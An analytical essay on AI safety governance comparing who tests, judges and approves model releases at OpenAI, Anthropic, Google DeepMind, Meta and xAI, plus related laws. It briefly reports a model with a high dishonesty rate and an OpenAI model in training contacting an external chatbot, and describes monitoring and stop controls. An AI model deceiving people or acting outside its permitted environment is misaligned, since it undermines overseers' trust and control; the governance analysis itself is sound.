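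## Who estimates, who commits and who decides at AI developers

At the large AI developers, employees run most of the safety tests and executives decide whether to release the model. The companies differ mainly in who judges the results and whether anyone outside management can stop a release. The table compares five of them, based on their own documents and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety.

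| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Staff, plus outsiders for the most capable models | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| Judges the results | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Internal councils | Leadership team | Unclear |
| Sets the release date | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
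| Makes the final decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear | Leadership team | Unclear |
| May overrule the assessors | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear | Leadership team | Unclear |
| What outsiders see | System cards, some incident reports | System cards, risk reports, some outside reviews | Model cards | Framework, some model reports | Framework, model cards |

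Safety frameworks govern whether a company may release a model but contain little about announcing release dates. OpenAI's framework, for example, does not require an executive to consult the assessors before announcing a date.

The index found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to release decisions. This is consistent with xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate far above the company's limit. However, the index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, four weeks before xAI's current framework took effect.

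### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve for a year, and leadership can reappoint them. Leadership can reject the group's recommendations or decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying.

There are reasonable arguments for letting the chief executive decide without the group's agreement. The group could block an urgent decision by repeatedly asking for more tests, and the chief executive could use the same power to stop a release that the group had approved. But the chief executive, Sam Altman, has also announced some of OpenAI's most prominent goals. He can therefore choose the people who judge whether OpenAI can safely meet those goals, and can proceed without their agreement. The framework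 also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible advice for choosing safeguards, but it makes the assessors partly responsible for the schedule.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. This is a strong check on paper, but it works only if the committee hears about the problem. The directors of TSB, a British bank, approved an IT migration without hearing that a test of the data centres had been cancelled.

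It has also become harder to tell who prepares the estimates. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides seem to agree that senior staff now handle the subjects separately. This may well help specialists judge their own subjects, but they could more easily miss a danger that combines two, such as a model using its hacking skills to interfere with AI research.

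### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

OpenAI wants documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it was still building towards, and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

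日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the safety reviews that OpenAI set out in November. A model has to pass one review before staff can use it outside its isolated research environment, and another before its public release to customers. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. In the first, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. In the second, reviewers also look at warnings that the monitoring system produced while staff were using the model.

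The reviews should catch some problems before a release date is close. They also put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. NASA's managers avoided that burden when they kept the foam strike off the list of anomalies. But the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case therefore needs a critical reader who gains nothing from approving it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them, so the critical readers are much the same people as before.

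OpenAI has gone further in separating the power to stop a model from the people training it. It can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers didn't write a stop function into their own programs, but someone still has to give the order. On 20 September, a model in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a misconfigured system. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours.

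### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company follows its safety policy. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer approved training and release decisions, received reports of violations and told the board about serious ones. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. They also proposed changes to the policy, which the board had to approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

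Stelling and colleagues checked twelve safety frameworks for an executive risk officer, a senior manager with explicit responsibility for risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a similar position. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25 percent each, and the median was zero. But such an officer isn't necessarily independent. Jared Kaplan, who took over the role at Anthropic in October 2024, was a founder of the company and its chief science officer. He understood the models very well and had a large stake in their success. By contrast, the mortgage risk managers who reduced defaults at the European bank had fixed salaries and didn't help to make the loans.

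The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, which designed the trust so that it could eventually choose most of the board. This gives the trust influence over who runs the company, but no part in estimating the risk of a particular model. A trustee who disagreed with an assessment would have to work through the directors, probably too slowly to affect a release planned within a month.

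Anthropic has let METR review its risk reports without being legally required to, but its policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances involving very capable models. The company's own estimate can therefore determine whether a second assessor is brought in, as it did for the bank lenders who avoided downgrading their loans. Reviews at fixed intervals wouldn't depend on that estimate.

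### Separations that developers lack

Several arrangements at AI developers resemble ones that made estimates more accurate elsewhere, but usually lack the part that removed the conflict of interest.

| What worked elsewhere, or looked promising | Nearest counterpart at the five developers |
|---|---|
| Senior engineers outside NASA's shuttle programme, with separate funding, decided on safety waivers | OpenAI's board committee can halt a release, but doesn't employ the assessors |
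| Loan officers in Argentina knew that a successor would soon take over their borrowers | One-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which leadership can renew |
| Mortgage risk managers with fixed pay had to approve riskier loans | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Spain's fiscal council gave only a qualified endorsement when it lacked information | Outside reviewers who publish their doubts, sometimes with redactions |
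| Gujarat assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund | None |
| Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings | None |
| Auditors earned more when repeat readings confirmed theirs | None |

The last three rows all come from the Gujarat experiment, which is the best evidence that changing how a company's assessors are hired and paid can make them more honest. No developer appears to use any of the three. A developer could hardly set up random assignment of assessors by itself, since it would still choose which assessors were in the pool. Letting an outside group rerun a random sample of its automated tests would be much easier.

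In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will independently evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors work on site in a secure environment. The protocols provide for talks with employees, dispute handling, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and they cover when the assessors may publish.

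Embedding assessors on site could solve some of the problems that come with distance, because they can speak to the engineer who ran a test instead of relying on a third-hand summary. Boeing's engineers had that advantage too, but the regulator never learned of a test pilot's slow response in the simulator. OpenAI chose its assessors, and they will presumably want to be invited back. The pilot program has only just begun, so there's no record yet of what happens when an embedded assessor finds something that would delay a launch.

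### Why developers keep assessors close

Developers have good practical reasons to use their own staff to run the tests. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests to find out what a determined attacker could do. It runs these tests on the most powerful settings and with the best available tools. The company's own researchers can build this version far more easily than an outsider could. They can also tell whether an odd result is probably a bug or might be a new ability.

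Repeating a developer's safety tests can take a lot of resources. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, its researchers tried to retrain it to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, to find out whether a malicious user could do so. According to OpenAI's account of its external testing, the retraining took so many resources that the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating it. The review took several weeks.

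A review like this is more likely to catch a badly designed test than a well-designed one that someone ran carelessly or stopped early. Gujarat's auditors were supposed to follow a sound method, and a reviewer who read only their reports would have seen plausible numbers just under the limit. For expensive tests, an assessor could repeat a small part of the work, such as one retraining run out of twenty, and compare the result with the developer's.

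A developer can also argue that somebody has to be responsible for the whole decision. A separate panel with a veto might object too often, whereas a chief executive also has to consider the downsides of a delay, such as patients waiting longer for a useful medical model.

These arguments support keeping the testers close more than they support letting the chief executive appoint the people who judge the testers' results. At the European bank, loan officers collected the information and someone else decided on the riskier applications. OpenAI could do something similar by leaving the testers where they are and having the board committee appoint the Safety Advisory Group and set its budget. Leadership could still overrule the group, but it would have to record its reasons and send them to the committee before the release. NASA worked roughly this way in 2006, when Michael Griffin overruled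 two senior officials whose objections were on record.

### How outside graders rate these arrangements

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

To produce the grades, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies from public documents and a survey. Of the five developers in the table, only xAI didn't answer the survey. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the experts agreed that the company was mediocre or disagreed about it.

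The index covers decision-making mainly under safety frameworks, rather than under "Governance & Accountability". Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate. A company with an excellent whistleblowing policy could therefore do well on governance even if its chief executive set the release date, chose the assessors and overruled them. Anthropic got a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The five companies rank in the same order on safety frameworks, but the gaps between them are smaller.

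The institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI. Two of its 37 indicators are whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. These have some connection to openness, but they reward companies for agreeing with the institute. With only two such indicators, they can't explain most of the difference between Anthropic and xAI.

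Stelling and colleagues used a narrower and more transparent method. They scored only the frameworks, and for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion they published the score, the passages it was based on and their reasoning. Their governance results are the most useful for comparing decision structures. The median company scored 20 percent on governance, while a company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would have scored 75 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Developers could therefore improve their governance largely by adopting practices already written into other developers' frameworks.

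That study measured companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. A company with a vague document would have scored badly even if its head of safety insisted on caution in practice. The scores also involve judgement, and they date from December 2025, before Anthropic and xAI rewrote their frameworks. Neither grading covers OpenAI's stage reviews or its embedded assessors. Both ranked Anthropic first, but it received only a C+ from the institute and 34 percent from Stelling and colleagues.

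### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. According to the website TensorFeed, the heaviest duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a certain amount of computing power.

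Under SB 53, employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a serious danger without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. The company must pass these reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, so a tester's warning can reach them without going through several layers of managers who might each have softened it. The channel is for substantial dangers to the public and violations of the law, so it may not help a tester who objects that a summary left out a caveat.

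New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law also requires developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will go further with SB 315, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

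How much an annual audit improves a developer's risk estimates will depend on details such as how the auditor is chosen and paid, which also mattered in Gujarat. The old system there also required an independent audit every year, and its auditors missed most of the violations. Illinois could get the same result if a developer can choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and switch auditors after a critical report. OpenAI has supported two California bills on this subject, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Standards can keep out incompetent auditors, but competent ones may still be lenient to keep a client.

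In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code requires a safety framework, which the developer sends to the EU's AI Office, and reports on individual models. It also calls for independent evaluators to test a risky model before release. A company can skip these tests if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company in a hurry little reason to search hard. Companies don't have to sign the Code, and Meta declined to in 2025.

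The maximum fines differ greatly. In the earlier example, a company avoided a delay costing $300 million by declaring its model below a threshold. A $1 million fine would be a third of 1 percent of that saving. The AI Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, twice the cost of the delay. The American laws probably work more through publicity, whistleblowers and the prospect of having to explain a violation to investors.

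### A second document for regulators

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less is less likely to be penalised. Critics worry that such legal duties will lead companies to make weaker safety promises. Two developers have responded to the law by writing a separate document for regulators and keeping their older policy as a voluntary one.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, it removed the implied promise to pause from the voluntary policy. SB 53 is unlikely to have caused the change, since Anthropic's explanation was mainly about competitors and Holden Karnofsky had started working on the rewrite long before the law took effect. But because the two documents were separate, Anthropic could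 probably drop the promise without changing the one that California enforces.

OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The two frameworks can be compared closely, although OpenAI was already preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

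| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal role | OpenAI's own policy | OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code |
| Harm it is meant to prevent | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Risks covered | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation, and loss of control |
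| Response to the highest level of hacking ability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No specific response; OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards under certain conditions | No such clause |
| Who handles changes | Safety Advisory Group reviews them, leadership decides | Legal department oversees them; OpenAI publishes material changes with reasons within 30 days |

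The complaint is right about the most demanding promise. Both documents describe the highest level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but OpenAI promises to halt only in the voluntary one. The compliance document also lists risk levels without specifying the safeguards required at each. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose because the Preparedness Framework attached particular safeguards to a "High" rating. A similar accusation would be much harder to make under the newer compliance document.

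In other respects, OpenAI promises more in the compliance document. It covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, and it has no clause about rivals. Stelling and colleagues had complained that developers could weaken a framework without explaining why, and publishing reasons within 30 days makes this harder. OpenAI also commits to considering every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. OpenAI can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This avoids reporting on a model that will soon be out of date, but it also lets OpenAI put off a risk assessment because of a planned release. If the release is delayed, OpenAI should reconsider the skipped update.

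Companies also make weak promises for reasons other than the law. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments before SB 53 applied, and the Future of Life Institute observed that several developers published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. If a company had had only one document, its lawyers might have cut the ambitious parts. Voluntary policies can also fall under the law, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban could cover a company that kept advertising a promise to halt after secretly deciding not to.

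Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to promise little by requiring every framework to state, for example, who makes the final decision, who appoints the assessors and what happens when an executive overrules them. Most of this would take developers very little effort to write down. It would also matter for the Illinois audits, because if auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework, a company with a vague one could pass every year without changing how it assesses risk.
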